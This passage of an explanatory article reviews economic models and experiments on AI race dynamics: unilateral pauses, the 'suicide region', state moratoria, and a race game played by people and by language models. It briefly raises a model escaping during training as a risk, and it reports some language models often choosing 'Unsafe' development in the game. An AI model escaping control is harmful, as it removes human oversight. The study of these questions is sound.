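In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger depends only on the frontier. Real AI probably poses both kinds of danger, and a lone pause does much more to reduce those that could start in any lab, such as a model escaping during training.

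Gan's formulas imply that the pause cuts the pausing lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. A lab that cared only about its own payoff would not volunteer to pause, and a voluntary agreement to adopt the common pace would break down for the same reason.

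### How rivals respond

In both models, rivals may slow down when one firm does, whereas people who oppose pausing alone usually assume that rivals would speed up or at least carry on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower slows down only after it has caught up, and only if both firms expect pacing. In Gan's model, rivals slow down because one competitor is very unlikely to win, so each of the other two already expects to win about half the time. Getting further ahead therefore raises a firm's expected earnings by a smaller proportion, while the danger from its own speed is unchanged.

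Gan's result depends on the size of the prize. When one of three labs slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. The baseline prize is exactly three times that amount, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals and only a large one slows them. With four labs, the threshold rises to eight times. The model therefore shows that a rival might slow down, but it is weak evidence that a real one would.

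Gan's model also leaves out some reasons for rivals to speed up. Labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't accelerate partway through when a competitor pauses, and they can't raise extra money from investors.

### Gan's inputs and the lower-risk case

The numbers depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The three labs, 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed the value of the prize, the productivity of research and the split between different sources of danger, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose a 50% research share. The 18 months of the race are therefore an input, while the 69 months under a common rule and the effects of a lone pause are results.

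Gan repeated the main calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe, which many researchers would still consider high. In that case, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% or 20% of the difference between a race and a common rule, depending on the order in which Gan removes the two causes of racing, down from 91% or 39% in the baseline.

Gan gives no figure for unilateral restraint in this case. If the rivals did not respond, the same formula would give a risk of roughly 18 or 19%, about 30% of the way to the level under the common rule. The assumed racing speed doesn't fit the model when baseline risk is below about 12%, because labs would then choose to go even faster without a contest.

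Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on pace. The Accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up. Its audits could still reduce the danger by making labs take safety more seriously. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would use some of the extra safety to race faster. That is a slightly larger reduction than one lab achieves by nearly stopping. With the same safety share and a common rule on pace, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan did not estimate whether the Accord's audits would raise safety shares that much.

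### When a worse disaster does not deter anyone

In the two-lab example, holding back is the best choice if the catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is no longer true once a race to AGI is under way.

Tan's model has two players, and the first to deploy AGI takes most or all of its value. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI is safe with probability 80%, a disaster would cost each player 500, and the second player gets nothing. If safe AGI is worth V, the expected payoffs are:

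- for the player that deploys first, 0.8V − 100 − 10
- for the player that waits, −100

Deploying first and letting the rival deploy first carry the same expected loss of 100 from a disaster, so that loss doesn't affect which option is better. Deploying first is better whenever V is above 12.5, but it makes an expected profit only if V is above 137.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". At V = 50, for example, a player deploys and expects to lose 70, because it expects to lose 100 if its rival deploys instead. If the disaster were twice as bad, the region would grow, because the upper limit would rise to 262.5 while the lower one stayed at 12.5.

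The result depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. A player then can't affect the chance of disaster, so it makes sense to ignore that chance. If waiting led the rival to wait too, neither would lose anything, and at V = 50 both would prefer that. Waiting could also make the eventual system safer. In Tan's formula, safety can improve with research time, but the comparison between leader and follower holds that time fixed.

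Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes the end of a race in which the rival accelerates by default. That is a poor description of the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some training, though it may be right about some future race between countries.

The model is more useful for showing what happens when developers think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose a developer believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going first now appears to prevent an expected loss of 50, so the developer would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. If each developer believes it is the safer one, both will rush, and at least one of them is wrong. By the same formula, a developer that thought its rival was safer would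 have a reason to stand aside.

Tan's suggested remedies are legal liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. If the prize were shared, with the numbers above, the second player would need to receive about 48% of the value for the suicide region to disappear.

### When a state would choose a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from Tan. They model two states that can race to build superintelligence or pause, and find that pausing is each state's best choice if a loss of control would be bad enough. In their model, a state's choice affects the chance of disaster, which they assume is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused.

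Roussel and colleagues measure the harm from losing control, C, in multiples of the benefit of winning safely. Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and the result depends fairly strongly on capability (σ = 0.1 in their notation). The paper's formulas then imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, which the researchers call "Trust". Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced.

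A state with a large lead can have a reason to pause alone at a much lower value of C. If it would win 88% of the time when both states behave the same way, it pauses while the weaker state races for C between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader fears a disaster more than losing, and the follower sees a chance to overtake. By the paper's formulas, the leader would still win 62% of the time, and the risk would fall from 15% to about 6%. If one of two evenly matched states paused alone, the risk would fall only to about 12%.

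So the lone pause achieves about 62% of what a joint pause would in one case and 18% in the other. This supports the argument that restraint is most useful from a developer that is well ahead. But the estimate for the leader is optimistic because a state that pauses in the model can still win, with only a fixed handicap. This makes the "moratorium" closer to slow and completely safe development. A company that really stopped would eventually lose to a rival that didn't.

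The two states in the model also play only once, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Roussel and colleagues derived the 15% from surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. The assumption that a pause removes all the risk is just as important and has less support. Two of the contributors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

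### An AI race played by people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests how people behave under competitive pressure, which none of these models shows. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a simple online race in pairs, each in the role of a company, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

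The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was proportional to how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

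In the two riskier groups, players could expect to score less if both raced than if both played safe. With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27. Yet over the first five rounds, participants across all three groups chose Safe only about 44% of the time.

Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people with a greater taste for risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the opponent had just done so.

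The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, has weaker support. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both findings came from unplanned analyses, and the researchers warn against reading either as proof of cause and effect.

If players do copy each other, one player's restraint could encourage the other's, as in an assurance game. The experiment didn't test this directly, because both players were always free to choose. In a better test, one player would commit to Safe for the whole race, and researchers would observe whether the opponent slowed down or took advantage.

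### The same race played by language models

In an August 2026 follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the game to seven language models. They compared 420 sets of the models' choices with those of 340 people from the original experiment. Domingos and Han also worked on the follow-up.

| Player | Share choosing Safe in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 83% |
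| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 46% |
| People | 44% |
| Three Gemini models | 17% to 27% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its choices depended much less on what its opponent had just done. The researchers also used the two GPT models to run 180 races with three, four or five players. Adding competitors did not make either model steadily less careful. GPT-5-nano chose Safe 84% of the time with three players, 73% with four and 78% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 13% and 16%.

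It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension separately, on a small, older model that was not one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race. Telling a model to play as a bold executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an AI that advised a company, or ran part of one, would act in a real race.

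### How far the games carry over to companies

The largest difference between the game and the AI race is that an unsafe player in the game risks only its own winnings. The experiments therefore can't show whether people hold back to protect others, which is central to the collective action problem. A participant who loses a few points also has much less at stake than a chief executive who might lose a company or cause a disaster.

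Companies differ from the players in other ways that could make them either more or less careful. They can talk to each other, hire evaluators, ask for laws and worry about their reputations. They also answer to investors and make decisions through many people over several years. In the game, each player could see exactly what the opponent had just done and how far ahead or behind it was, while a real developer often has to guess. If restraint lasts because rivals copy it, that difference could matter a great deal, since rivals learned of the 2026 training pauses too late to copy them.
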